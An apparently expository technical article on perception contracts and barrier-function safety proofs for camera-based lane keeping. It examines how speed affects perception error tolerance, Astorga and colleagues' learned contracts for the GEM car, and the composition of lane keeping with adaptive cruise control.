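A single contract can cover a range of speeds if it accepts a percept only when that percept is harmless at every speed in the range. For 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, this is only slightly stricter than necessary: at the edge of the band, the slow car has to meet the fast car's limit of 10.2° instead of its own 12.2°. For 2.5 to 30 m/s, the contract is too strict to be practical. A car at 2.5 m/s would need a heading estimate accurate to 1.0°, a twelfth of the error it could tolerate, so the network would constantly violate the contract without endangering anyone.

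A contract that covers the whole speed range needs no speed reading of its own and no rules for switching between speed regimes. It also rejects percepts that are harmless only because the car is moving slowly. Astorga and colleagues describe a simulated car in the rightmost of three lanes, pointing towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller keeps the heading when it should steer right. The invariant holds at low speed but fails at higher speed. A monitor that checks only the current step would accept this percept on a slow drive, but the whole-range contract rejects it.

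Astorga and colleagues also found that computing such a contract took about three to nine times as long per region when they let the speed vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s as when they fixed it at 2.8 m/s.

With separate contracts for speed bands, each band has its own limits, and the car switches between contracts according to its speed. Since the tolerance falls as 1/v, each band's top speed should be a constant multiple of its bottom speed, not a constant number of metres per second above it. Four bands that each double the speed cover 2.5 to 30 m/s, but a car at the bottom of a band then loses half its tolerance. Keeping that loss below 20% requires twelve bands.

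Switching between speed bands is simple if all bands share one invariant that does not include speed. Each contract keeps the car in the same set, so the car may change bands in any round. The bands only have to overlap by the speedometer's maximum error.

Using a different invariant for each speed band makes certification harder. An engineer might want a wider strip at high speed, because moving the edge from 1.2 m to 1.8 m raises the heading tolerance at 30 m/s from 1.0° to 1.5°. But a car that is 1.5 m off centre when it brakes would then enter the slower band outside that band's invariant, and the proof would no longer apply. A rule can delay acceleration until the car is well centred, but it must never delay braking, so each slower band's invariant has to contain the faster band's. The fastest band therefore has the narrowest strip and the smallest tolerance, even though the engineer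 wanted more tolerance at high speed.

If speed is part of the state, both the contract M(x) and the invariant can depend continuously on v. For the rectangle, the formula above is already such a contract because it gives a limit for each speed. Learned contracts would need speed as a third grid dimension, and dividing it into ten intervals would increase the grid from 160 cells to 1,600. At the earlier rate of about seven seconds per cell, the optimisation would take about three hours, which is manageable, but at 300 images per cell it would need 480,000 images.

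The proof also needs an equation for how v changes, with limits on braking and acceleration. An invariant such as V1 ≤ 0.19 must hold under every permitted change of speed, so the safety argument also depends on how the car brakes. Modelling changes in speed adds little for lane keeping alone, with an invariant that does not include speed, but it is necessary when the safety property itself involves speed, such as keeping a distance from the car in front.

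### Does speed also make the percept worse?

Speed changes the error the car can tolerate, and it may also change the error the network makes. The Illinois experiments do not isolate the second effect. The group built the contracts from single rendered images of randomly chosen positions, and a still image of a road looks the same at any speed. Astorga and colleagues used the same training images for the fixed speed and for the range of speeds. They scored the contracts mainly on images from simulated drives, but did not report how LaneNet's errors varied with speed.

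Real cameras take time to expose each image, and the car moves while the shutter is open. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection of driving videos with artificially added camera faults, describes a typical set-up in which a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen records 30 images per second, with a shutter time of 1/40 s at night. At these settings, a car moving at 2.8 m/s travels 9 cm between images and 7 cm during each exposure. At 30 m/s, it travels 1 m between images, including 75 cm while the shutter is open.

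How much forward motion blurs the picture depends on where the camera points. *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow* (2025) calculates the exposure limit for a camera pointing straight down from 0.6 m above the road. At 40 m/s, the exposure must not exceed 170 microseconds to keep the blur below 1%. The night shutter in *DRIVE-C* stays open almost 150 times as long.

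Motion blurs the images from a forward-facing lane camera far less than those from a sideways-facing one. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) uses a general formula in which the blur is greatest, and proportional to speed, when the image plane is parallel to the direction of travel, as it is when the camera faces sideways. For a forward-facing camera, the same formula gives a smear of roughly v·e/z times a point's distance from the image centre, where v is the speed, e the exposure time and z the distance ahead. For a marking 20 m ahead and an exposure time of 1/40 s, the smear is about 0.35% of the marking's distance from the image centre at 2.8 m/s and 4% at 30 m/s. Points closer to the car smear more, and *Vehicle Kinematics-Based Image Augmentation against Motion Blur for Object Detectors* (2023) likewise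 links blur to high speed and near objects in simulated test scenes for driver assistance.

On straight lanes, the direction of the blur matters more than its length. When a car drives parallel to a painted line, each point of the line moves along the line in the image. The blur lengthens the dashes and fills some of the gaps between them, but it barely changes the line's sideways position, which determines d and ψ. By this geometric argument, blur from forward speed alone should add little error on a straight road with clear paint. The argument is weaker on bends, on bumpy roads that shake the camera, and where the paint is so worn that blurring it into the asphalt removes the remaining contrast.

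Exposure also makes the image older. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) tested a system that recognises places along a route, with simulated exposures of up to ten seconds. Recognition was surprisingly robust, but the matches lagged further behind the true position as the exposure grew, because the image averages over places the camera has already passed. By the same logic, a shutter time of 1/40 s makes a lane image about 12 ms older than its time stamp, which is small compared with the time a network may need to process the image.

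In the bicycle model, when the GEM is 1.2 m out and parallel to the lane, the Stanley law turns it at about 17.5° per second, whatever its speed. A 0.1 s delay in perception therefore produces a heading error of about 1.75°. This is well within the tolerance of 10.9° at 2.8 m/s but exceeds the tolerance of 1.0° at 30 m/s. At first the error is harmless because it makes the car turn inwards too sharply. When the car straightens again, the error changes sign and the car swings past the direction it should take.

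In a linear approximation of the model, these swings die out at low speeds but grow above about 34 m/s if every percept is one round old, 21 m/s if it is two rounds old (0.1 s) and 14.5 m/s if it is three rounds old. A controller can reduce the problem by predicting the car's current position from the old percept and its own steering commands, but the Stanley law in the Illinois papers doesn't do this.

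Data from real roads suggest that lane-keeping systems become less reliable at high speed, but don't isolate the cause. In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of classifier to predict from road, weather and speed whether an ordinary car's system would work normally, deviate by at least 0.25 m or switch itself off. The resulting thresholds suggest that reliability typically degrades above 60.7 mph (27 m/s). Curvature and lane markings were the dominant factors, followed by weather and lighting.

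The threshold comes from a statistical model, not from an experiment in which the same car drove the same road at different speeds. Fast roads differ from slow ones in many other ways, and a deviation may come from the network, the planning software or the limits of the steering. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset behind the study, in which the reference for the car's position comes from a second camera-based network that blur may also affect. The dataset covers 62 car models at speeds from below 20 to above 45 mph, so it could support a more direct comparison if someone added an independent position sensor.

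Road studies tend to focus on influences other than speed. *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain* evaluates the lane detection of a common commercial Mobileye camera on 9,351 sections of rural road. It combines six light and weather conditions with a wide variety of markings and bends. Measuring how e_d and e_ψ depend on speed would require repeating such drives over the same sections at several speeds and comparing the percepts with an accurate position.

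### Why the model fails at motorway speed

The last row of the tolerance table, 1.0° at 30 m/s, follows from the equations but is not correct for a real car, because the bicycle model assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point at any speed. In the model, a car that is 1.2 m out of position and parallel to the lane accelerates sideways at 0.85 m/s² when travelling at 2.8 m/s, 3.1 m/s² at 10 m/s and 9.3 m/s² at 30 m/s. The last figure is almost the acceleration of gravity and close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, although the correction should be gentle. At 30 m/s, a heading error of 1° alone would produce 9 m/s².

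In the model, the wheels can also jump from one angle to any other between two rounds. Production systems limit how hard they steer and how quickly the steering force can change. Wang and colleagues derive that, in a bend at constant speed, the required sideways acceleration grows with v², apart from a contribution from road banking, and the rate at which steering torque must build up on entering the bend grows with v³. Between 2.8 and 30 m/s, these demands rise by factors of about 115 and 1,230. In one of their recordings, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 m to the right in a sharp left-hand bend because its sideways acceleration could not keep up with the curvature.

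A real car at 30 m/s responds less violently to a wrong percept than the model predicts, which helps, but it also responds more slowly to the next correct one. The kinematic equations alone cannot show which effect is larger, so they cannot show whether 1.0° is too strict or too lax. Wang and colleagues found that production cars, despite their slower response, stayed within 0.2 m of their lane's centre on clear, nearly straight roads with visible markings. A proof for these cars would need a model with tyre forces and a limited steering rate. In such a model, the sideways velocity and the wheel angle become part of the state, so an invariant in d and ψ alone is no longer enough.

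## One perception contract for a range of speeds

The bicycle model describes a car at jogging pace well enough for a proof, although it fails at motorway speed. In 2023, Astorga and colleagues used it to compute contracts for the GEM, both at a constant 2.8 m/s and at any speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s (9 to 11 km/h). The earlier contracts accepted every percept inside a ball around the network's average output. The 2023 contracts have no fixed shape, and the method learns from examples which percepts they should accept.

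### How a learner and a solver build a contract

The program, called Perceptor, works on one region of states at a time. It starts with pairs of numbers, the ground truth for an image and LaneNet's percept. A pair is labeled harmless if the car keeps the invariant when it acts on the percept, and harmful otherwise. A learner then builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that each compare a number with a threshold. The tree, which must classify every pair correctly, is the proposed contract.

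Gurobi, the solver from the earlier study, then searches for a harmful percept that the tree accepts. In the speed-range setting, it can also vary the speed. If it finds one, the new pair goes back to the learner labeled "harmful", and the learner builds another tree. The loop ends when Gurobi finds no more counterexamples.

Suppose every image from a region on the left of the lane gave a harmless percept. A tree that accepts everything classifies these pairs of state and percept correctly, so the learner may propose it. Gurobi could then return a counterexample in which the car is 1.1 m left of the centre line, points 7° back towards it and travels at 3.0 m/s, while the percept places the car 1 m right of the line. The controller would steer left and V would grow. The next tree must reject this pair and still accept all the harmless ones.

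The group tried two sets of questions for the tree. The first uses only two features, the perception errors e_d and e_ψ, and their sums and differences, so the tree's limits are the same everywhere in a region. The second uses four features, the true offset and heading and the estimates of both, so the limits can vary with position. Both sets consist of linear inequalities, which keeps the solver's problem manageable.

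The training set has 24,144 simulated images covering the same positions, headings, roads and lighting as the earlier study. The group divided the positions and headings into 40 regions, with about 600 images each. It used the same images for both speed settings, but in the speed-range setting a percept counts as harmless only if it is harmless at every speed in the range.

### The threshold ρ

The invariant in all these experiments is

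V' ≤ max(V, ρ)

where V = √(d² + ψ²) is the error function before the round and V' its value afterwards. Above the threshold ρ, V must not grow. Below ρ it may grow, but only up to ρ.

With ρ = 0, V must never grow, and no real network is accurate enough near the lane centre to ensure this. Under this strict invariant, 18 of the 40 regions were unsafe, meaning that they contained at least one harmful training percept. With ρ = 1.0, the number fell to ten. With two features at constant speed, the average search time per safe region also fell from 577 to 72 seconds, and Perceptor found contracts for all 30 safe regions instead of 18 out of 22.

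As with the relaxed invariant of the 2022 study, much of this improvement does not come from LaneNet. The paper gives limits for only one region, which is 0.6 m wide and covers about 3° of heading, and this implies a grid of four strips by ten. Under the bicycle equations, a car that starts the round within 0.6 m of the centre line and 15° of the lane's direction ends it with V below 0.8, even at 3.0 m/s with the wheels turned fully the wrong way. A contract for the 20 inner regions can therefore accept every percept. All ten unsafe regions must be among the 20 outer ones, where a single percept can do harm, so LaneNet produced harmful percepts in half of those regions.

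Relaxing the invariant also widens the existing gap between the states it allows and the states the contracts cover. The contracts cover headings of up to 15°, but V ≤ 1.0 allows headings of up to 57° on the centre line. At 3.0 m/s, one bad percept can turn a centred car from 15° to 18°. V is then 0.33, so the invariant holds, but no contract covers the car's new state and the induction cannot continue.

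### A learned rule in words

Astorga and colleagues print one contract in full. It applies to a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and points 6° to 9° to the right, back towards the centre. Written in terms of the perception errors, it works as follows:

- If e_d + e_ψ is below 0.163, accept the percept as long as e_ψ is below 0.132 rad (7.6°).
- If e_d + e_ψ is between 0.163 and 0.415, accept it only if y + θ minus the estimated heading error is at least 0.859.
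- If e_d + e_ψ is 0.415 or more, reject it.

The sums add metres to radians, as V does. A positive e_d makes this car seem too far to the right, and a positive e_ψ makes it seem to point too far to the right. Both make the controller steer left, away from the centre. The rule limits these errors but sets no lower bound on either, because a negative error only turns the car more sharply towards the centre. A ball cannot represent this one-sided limit because it bounds errors in both directions.

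The middle condition depends on the car's position. If the heading estimate is exact and the car points 7.4° to the right, the condition holds only when the car is about 1.12 m or more from the centre. At those distances, the car may seem up to 0.415 m closer to the centre than it is, while at 0.7 m it may seem only 0.163 m closer.

This is the opposite of what safety requires. The rule accepts some percepts that make V grow at 0.6 m, so it must come from an experiment with ρ = 1.0. Under that invariant, no single percept can harm a car in this region until the car is more than 0.9 m out. The learner only has to separate the harmless samples from the counterexamples. It does not look for the largest safe set, so its thresholds depend partly on which percepts were sampled. The rule is still sound, but it rejects many harmless percepts.

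The group doubts that a person could write such rules by hand, because they would have to predict the network's errors in each region. However, the finished trees are small. In safe regions with ρ = 1.0, they average fewer than two paths and never have more than six.

### What the speed range costs

The results for ρ = 1.0 are:

| Features | Speed | Safe regions solved | Unsafe regions solved | Average time, safe regions | Most rounds, safe regions |
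|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.8 m/s | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 72 s | 24 |
| Two | 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 252 s | 92 |
| Four | 2.8 m/s | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 97 s | 79 |
| Four | 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 321 s | 141 |

Astorga and colleagues claim 30 out of 30 in the text for four features at constant speed, but their results table gives 26. The lower figure is probably correct, because a second table reports contracts for 33 of the 40 regions in this setting, which matches 26 safe regions and seven unsafe ones.

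The four-feature learner solved more regions when the speed could vary, which seems odd. A percept that is harmless at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s is also harmless at 2.8 m/s, so the 30 safe regions must be the same in both settings, and any contract for the range also works at the constant speed. Contracts therefore existed for the four regions that Perceptor failed to solve at the constant speed, but the search did not find them, perhaps because of unhelpful counterexamples or numerical trouble. The two failures with two features over the speed range may have a different cause, since a rule that ignores the car's position may be too simple there.

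The average times cover only the solved regions. At these rates, a full set of four-feature contracts for the speed range takes about five hours, compared with just under an hour for the incomplete set at constant speed. Five hours is acceptable because engineers run the computation before the car drives.

The experiment is weak evidence of how much tolerance a contract loses when it has to cover several speeds, because the speed range is so narrow. For a car at the edge of the 1.2 m band, the heading tolerance is 10.9° at 2.8 m/s and 10.2° at 3.0 m/s. This small change did not make any safe region unsafe. The extra time comes from the additional unknown in the problem Gurobi solves.

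Only the four-feature contracts for the speed range cover all 40 regions. LaneNet does not conform even to these, because in the ten unsafe regions they must exclude some of the percepts that the network produced in training.

### The misread three-lane road

In the earlier example of the misread three-lane road, a car in the rightmost lane keeps heading towards the middle one because LaneNet detects only three lines, as if the road had two lanes. The error is harmless at low speed but breaks the invariant at higher speed.

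Astorga and colleagues give no numbers for this scene, but the bicycle equations show how it can happen. Suppose the car is 0.97 m left of its lane centre and points 8° to the left, while the network estimates that it is centred and aligned. The controller therefore leaves the wheels straight. V is 0.980 before the round. At 2.5 m/s it rises to 0.997, still below ρ = 1.0. At 3.0 m/s the car moves further sideways in the same time, so V reaches 1.001 and the invariant fails.

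The contract rejects this percept at either speed, while a monitor that only checks the car's state would pass the slow car. If LaneNet recovers in the next round, that monitor records no violation during a slow test drive, although a slightly faster car could not have tolerated the error. Checking percepts against the contract therefore lets a test at one speed provide evidence about the whole range.

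Here, "harmless at low speed" describes an error that lasts a single round. If the network repeats the error, the slow car breaks the invariant one round later and crosses the lane boundary after about three seconds. Such errors tend to persist from one image to the next.

Astorga and colleagues write that a percept that passes the check is also safe on a wet road, but that holds only if the model of the car includes skidding, and the GEM's equations do not. The check also cannot predict what LaneNet would output at another speed. It tests whether the same percept would be safe at that speed, but a faster car might record a different image and so get a different percept.

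Evaluating a contract takes about 0.003 seconds, well within the car's 0.05-second round. But the contract compares the percept with the true offset and heading, which an ordinary car has to estimate from camera images. The group therefore proposes this kind of monitoring for test drives in which additional sensors measure the car's position. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a survey co-written by one of the inventors of perception contracts, likewise calls them useful for verification in advance but limited as monitors on the road. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) points out that a monitor that receives only images has to infer the distances and speeds in its safety rule and allow for errors in that inference.

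### What the test precision measures

To test the contracts on new images, the group simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds. Each drive gave at least 400 pairs of ground truth and percept, or at least 320,000 in total. Precision here means the share of pairs that the contract classifies correctly, by accepting harmless percepts and rejecting harmful ones.

| Invariant | Features | Safe regions | Unsafe regions |
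|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | Two | 90.44% | 90.72% |
| ρ = 0 | Four | 91.58% | 53.58% |
| ρ = 1.0 | Two | 99.91% | 79.59% |
| ρ = 1.0 | Four | 99.89% | 88.57% |

For the earlier ball-shaped contracts, precision was the share of LaneNet's percepts that the contract accepted, so it measured conformance. Under the new definition, precision measures how often the contract classifies pairs correctly, so it goes up when LaneNet produces a harmful percept and the contract rejects it. A network that endangered the car in every round could give a contract a precision of 100%. The safety proof requires knowing how often the network violates the contract, and the table doesn't show this.

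It does show how often the contracts raise false alarms. If Gurobi's check is right, a finished contract accepts no harmful percepts, so every misclassified pair must be a harmless percept that the contract rejects. With two features and ρ = 1.0, the contract wrongly rejected about one in five percepts in the unsafe regions.

The figures near 99.9% are less impressive than they look because they come from the safe regions. If the grid is four by ten, two thirds of those regions lie so close to the centre that every percept is harmless, and a contract that accepts everything would score 100% in them.

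The table also does not separate the two speed settings, since it has one row for each combination of ρ and feature set, and Astorga and colleagues do not say how fast the test cars drove. We therefore don't know how well the speed-range contracts in particular carry over to new images.

### Comparison with the ball-shaped contracts

The group also ran Hsieh and colleagues' 2022 method on the same car, with ρ = 1.0. That method cannot handle a range of speeds, so they used a constant 2.8 m/s. The test images came from uniformly random positions instead of simulated drives.

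| | Learned, two features | Learned, four features | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
| Harmless training percepts accepted, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.68% |
| Harmless training percepts accepted, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.94% |
| Test precision, safe regions | 99.90% | 99.89% | 96.44% |
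| Test precision, unsafe regions | 96.40% | 96.61% | 56.83% |

All figures except those in the first row are averages over regions. In the worst unsafe region, the ball accepted none of the harmless training percepts. The ball extends only as far as the nearest harmful percept, even in directions where the car could tolerate much larger errors. The learned contracts accept nearly all the harmless training percepts because the method requires it. The group attributes the few rejections to numerical errors in Gurobi.

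The comparison somewhat favours the learned contracts. The ball's averages include all 40 regions, while a learned contract has a score only in regions that Perceptor solved. The regions it didn't solve may well be harder. With two features, only two regions are missing, so this can't explain a gap of 40 percentage points in the unsafe regions.

The scores also depend on how the test images are chosen. In the unsafe regions, the two-feature contracts with ρ = 1.0 scored 96.40% on images from random positions but 79.59% on images from simulated drives. The second figure is calculated from all the pairs together instead of averaged over regions, which may account for part of the difference. But a moving car also visits some states in a region more often than others, depending on its own steering errors.

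### Where the proof is incomplete

Some of the contracts have not been fully proved safe, even for the model. Gurobi approximates sines and arctangents and works with rounded numbers, so it sometimes returns a counterexample that the contract already excludes. Perceptor uses a second solver, Z3, to detect these false counterexamples. If Gurobi returns only false counterexamples, Perceptor treats the contract as safe, although a real one might still exist. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that they have technically not proved safety in these cases, and they do not report how many contracts this affects. A solver that handles trigonometric functions with guaranteed error bounds could settle whether these contracts are safe for the model.

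The learning method also treats each image separately. Real systems often combine several frames to smooth out brief errors, and the group lists contracts for image sequences as future work. Such a contract could accept an isolated misreading but reject one that lasts half a second, which would suit the three-lane example better than a rule for single rounds. It would also have many more variables, since every frame adds a percept.

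All the roads are straight and simulated, and the highest speed is 3.0 m/s, about that of a slow cyclist. The results don't support extending the contracts to higher speeds, because Gurobi checked none and a faster car can leave the invariant after a percept that the contract accepts.

In January 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the Illinois team had proved the safety of lane tracking for cars. This is a stronger claim than the 2023 paper makes. The paper calls a contract a conjectured specification and says that nobody can prove safety in the real environment. Luca Carlone, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was not part of the team, told the magazine that he saw the main contributions as the idea of the perception contract and the methods for constructing one, because perception only has to be good enough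 not to endanger the car.

The inventors have also given different accounts of whether neural network verifiers could close the gap. Astorga and colleagues suggest using them to check a network against its contract, but Mitra and colleagues rule this out in their survey. A network verifier proves how outputs depend on pixels, while a contract compares the output with a ground truth that is not part of the network's input. The survey's position is sounder as long as nobody has a formula linking the ground truth to the image.

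### Extensions since 2025

Perceptor's loop is not guaranteed to end. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, provide such a guarantee for a related problem. Their program searches for the error function, which the GEM study took as given. It uses samples of the system's motion and a known limit on how sharply that motion can differ between nearby states (a Lipschitz bound), and doesn't need the system's equations. After a finite number of rounds, it either finds a suitable function or shows that the chosen family of functions contains none. They tested it on benchmark systems with two or three state variables and no camera. A similar guarantee for contracts would distinguish regions where no contract exists from those where the search failed to find one.

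In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) strengthen the property a contract guarantees. The GEM's invariant lets the car stay a metre off centre forever, whereas the new contracts require the error function to keep falling until the vehicle reaches a target region. If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of light or snow conditions and tries again. Li, Ji and colleagues describe their contracts as a strict generalisation of the earlier ones, though in practice they again use a ball, whose centre and radius vary with the state. They also add a statistical bound on conformance, which the 2023 study lacks. But their test case is an aircraft on an approach path with a constant reference speed of 10 m/s, so they explore a range of weather and light conditions.

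When engineers retrain LaneNet, the proof of preservation remains valid because it doesn't involve the network, but the conformance tests no longer apply. The new network may also err in directions that the old contract rejects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends versioning contracts and updating them along with the model, the training data and the operating conditions.

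*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful extension for varying speed. The researchers note that perception error depends on the state, and give images blurred at high speed as an example. Their method measures the error on recorded runs and derives bounds by conformal prediction. In its simplest form, conformal prediction sorts N measured errors and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. A new error from the same source then stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 measurements and α = 0.05, the bound is the 950th smallest error.

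Geng and colleagues compute separate error bounds for different regions of the state space, choosing the regions to make the bounds as tight as possible. They then calculate every state the system can reach if its errors stay within those bounds. Their method derives the bounds from the network's behavior, whereas a perception contract derives them from what the controller can tolerate. The method's guarantee holds with a chosen confidence for a whole run, but only for runs of a fixed length that start under the same conditions as the recorded runs.

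The two test systems were a simulated car that uses a camera and has to climb out of a valley, and a one-tenth-scale racing car that measures distances with a laser. For the GEM, speed could be one of the dimensions that define the regions, so that a faster car would get its own error bound. This would require images recorded in motion at many speeds, with the blur and delay of a real camera, but the 24,144 existing images are stills without blur or delay.

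## Lane keeping combined with cruise control

On a motorway, adaptive cruise control often sets the speed while the lane-keeping controller steers. Cruise control accelerates to the driver's chosen speed and brakes when a slower car is ahead. Each controller affects the other, because speed changes how the car responds to steering, and cornering slightly changes how it accelerates. Two 2016 papers split the safety proof into one part per controller: *Interdependence quantification for compositional control synthesis* (Smith, Nilsson and Ozay) and *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues). The second paper covers speeds from 15 to 30 m/s (54 to 108 km/h), but its controllers receive exact measurements instead of a vision network's estimates.

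### A car model with tyre forces

In the GEM's equations, the wheels roll exactly where they point. Real tyres slip sideways a little, and the slip produces the force that turns the car. Xu and colleagues therefore use the dynamic bicycle model, which has four state variables: the sideways position y, the heading θ relative to the lane, the car's sideways velocity u (measured across its own axis) and its turning rate r. The force on each axle is proportional to its slip angle, the angle between the direction in which the wheels point and the direction in which they travel:

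front force = Cf·(δ − (u + lf·r)/v)

rear force = −Cr·(u − lr·r)/v

Cf and Cr are the stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres, and lf and lr are the distances from the axles to the centre of mass. The division by v is geometry: the same sideways velocity makes a smaller angle with the direction of travel when the car moves faster. With mass m and rotational inertia I, Newton's laws then give

dy/dt = u + v·θ

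du/dt = −(Cf + Cr)/(m·v)·u + [(lr·Cr − lf·Cf)/(m·v) − v]·r + (Cf/m)·δ

dθ/dt = r − ω

dr/dt = (lr·Cr − lf·Cf)/(I·v)·u − (lf²·Cf + lr²·Cr)/(I·v)·r + (lf·Cf/I)·δ

where ω is the rate at which the road turns, equal to v/R in a bend of radius R. The parameters that Xu and colleagues give for a 1,650 kg saloon car lead to these values:

| Effect | Depends on | 15 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways drift per degree of heading | v | 0.26 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
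| Rate at which sideways velocity dies out | 1/v | 9.4 per second | 4.7 per second |
| Rate at which turning dies out | 1/v | 11.9 per second | 6.0 per second |
| Initial sideways acceleration per degree of steering | neither | 1.4 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |

A faster car drifts more for the same heading, and its tyres take longer to damp the motion. At the GEM's speed of 2.8 m/s, sideways slip in this saloon would decay at a rate of 50 per second, so most of it would be gone within one 0.05 s round. A model without slip therefore works at that speed.

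### The barrier condition

The GEM proofs compare the state before and after one round. In continuous time, a barrier function does the same job. This is a function B of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. (The control literature calls it h, a letter already taken here by the perception function.) The car stays in the set if

dB/dt ≥ −γ·B

for some constant γ > 0. On the boundary, B is zero, so its rate of change cannot be negative and the car cannot cross. Inside the set, B may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. With γ = 2 per second, the value Xu and colleagues use, B keeps at least 14% of its value over any one second. Ames and colleagues (2017), in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs for safety critical systems*, prove that for closed and bounded sets this approach loses nothing: such a set is invariant exactly when it has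 a barrier function, provided that any increasing function of B may replace γ·B.

A steered car needs a *control* barrier function, for which every state in the set has at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition. In each round, the on-board program solves a small optimisation problem to change an ordinary controller's command as little as possible while meeting the condition. Ames and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and comfort or target speed as soft constraints, which the program relaxes when they conflict with safety.

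The distance to the lane edge is not a control barrier function for this car, because its rate of change, −(u + v·θ), does not contain the steering angle δ. If the car is at the edge and drifting outwards, no steering command can stop the drift at that instant, because steering changes the sideways acceleration first and the sideways velocity only afterwards. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar, 2025) treats this problem for vehicles in general. Including the sideways velocity in B solves it, because the condition then starts to act while there is still room to stop the drift.

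### Sideways stopping distance

How much room the car needs follows from the formula for braking distance. A car pointing away from the lane's direction by an angle ψ moves sideways at v·sin ψ. If the tyres can slow this motion at a rate a, it stops after

(v·sin ψ)²/(2a)

The table uses a = 0.3 g, or 2.94 m/s². Its last column, found by solving the formula for the angle, gives the largest angle from which the car can still stop its drift within 0.9 m, the offset limit that Xu and colleagues set.

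| Forward speed | Stopping distance at ψ = 0.1 rad (5.7°) | Largest angle with 0.9 m of room |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.17 m | 13.3° |
| 15 m/s | 0.38 m | 8.8° |
| 20 m/s | 0.68 m | 6.6° |
| 30 m/s | 1.52 m | 4.4° |

The distance grows with the square of speed, while the permitted angle shrinks as 1/v. At 30 m/s, a car pointing 0.1 rad outwards leaves the 0.9 m band even if it starts from the lane centre. The tolerance in the kinematic formula also fell as 1/v, but because of the Stanley law. This limit comes from tyre grip, so no steering law can avoid it.

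The formula leads directly to a barrier function. Let w be the outward sideways speed and take

B = (room left) − w²/(2a)

While the car drifts outwards, the room shrinks at the rate w. If the controller brakes the drift at the full rate a, the second term also shrinks at the rate w, so B stays constant and the condition is satisfied. The second term applies only to outward motion, because a car moving inwards needs no stopping distance. Gacsi and colleagues build a general version of this one-sided rule and show on a pendulum that it gives a larger safe set than the standard construction. Their theory sets no limit on the control input, so tyre grip and steering limits need separate treatment.

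Three other things use up room or grip:

- **Delay.** If perception and steering take 0.1 s to respond, the car in the last row drifts another 0.3 m before the correction starts.
- **Bends.** Following a road that turns at 0.1 rad/s takes 3 m/s² at 30 m/s. This is already slightly more than 0.3 g, so nothing is left for stopping an outward drift.
- **Acceleration.** Speeding up at 0.25 g with ψ = 0.1 rad increases the sideways speed by 0.25 m/s every second, which cancels about 8% of the sideways braking.

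The last item matters for the proof because this B contains v. A car that is safe at 15 m/s can leave the set by speeding up, even if its position and heading stay the same.

### One safe set for a range of speeds

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for a barrier function that contains only y, u, θ and r. The safe set is then the same at every speed, like the rectangle for the GEM.

At any fixed speed, the lateral equations are linear. When the speed varies, they become a family of linear models, one for each v, which control engineers call a linear parameter-varying system. According to Xu and colleagues, Smith and colleagues represent the car this way, in discrete time. They then use an iterative algorithm to compute an invariant set for each controller.

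Three models can bound the infinite family. Speed enters the equations only through v and 1/v. Between 15 and 30 m/s, the points (v, 1/v) form a curve that fits inside a triangle with corners at (15, 1/15), (30, 1/30) and (20, 1/22.5). The first two corners represent the car at its slowest and fastest. The third doesn't correspond to any real car, because it uses a speed of 20 m/s in some terms and 22.5 m/s in others. Every model in the family is a weighted average of the three corner models. Since dB/dt is linear in the rates of change, a steering command that satisfies the barrier condition for all three satisfies it at every speed in the range. The drawback is that one command has to work for all three.

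Xu and colleagues use a different technique that keeps the exact curve and lets the steering depend on v. They multiply the barrier condition by v, which removes the fractions and leaves a polynomial that must be non-negative for all speeds in the range. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative, and optimisation software can search for such sums. To restrict the requirement to the speed range, the search may add a term (30 − v)(v − 15) times another sum of squares, since this term is non-negative only between 15 and 30. A small example shows the principle:

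v − 15 = (1/15)·(v − 15)² + (1/15)·(30 − v)(v − 15)

Both terms on the right are non-negative in the range, so v − 15 is too. The real search does this in six variables: the four states, the speed and the road's turning rate.

Searching for B and the steering law at the same time is too hard because the two multiply each other. The algorithm instead starts from a standard linear controller designed for one speed and finds some B for it. It then alternates between improving the steering law with B fixed and enlarging the safe set with the steering law fixed, and the set never shrinks from one round to the next. Xu and colleagues report that the safe set obtained directly from such a linear controller is unacceptably small, and that deriving it this way ignores bends and the steering limit.

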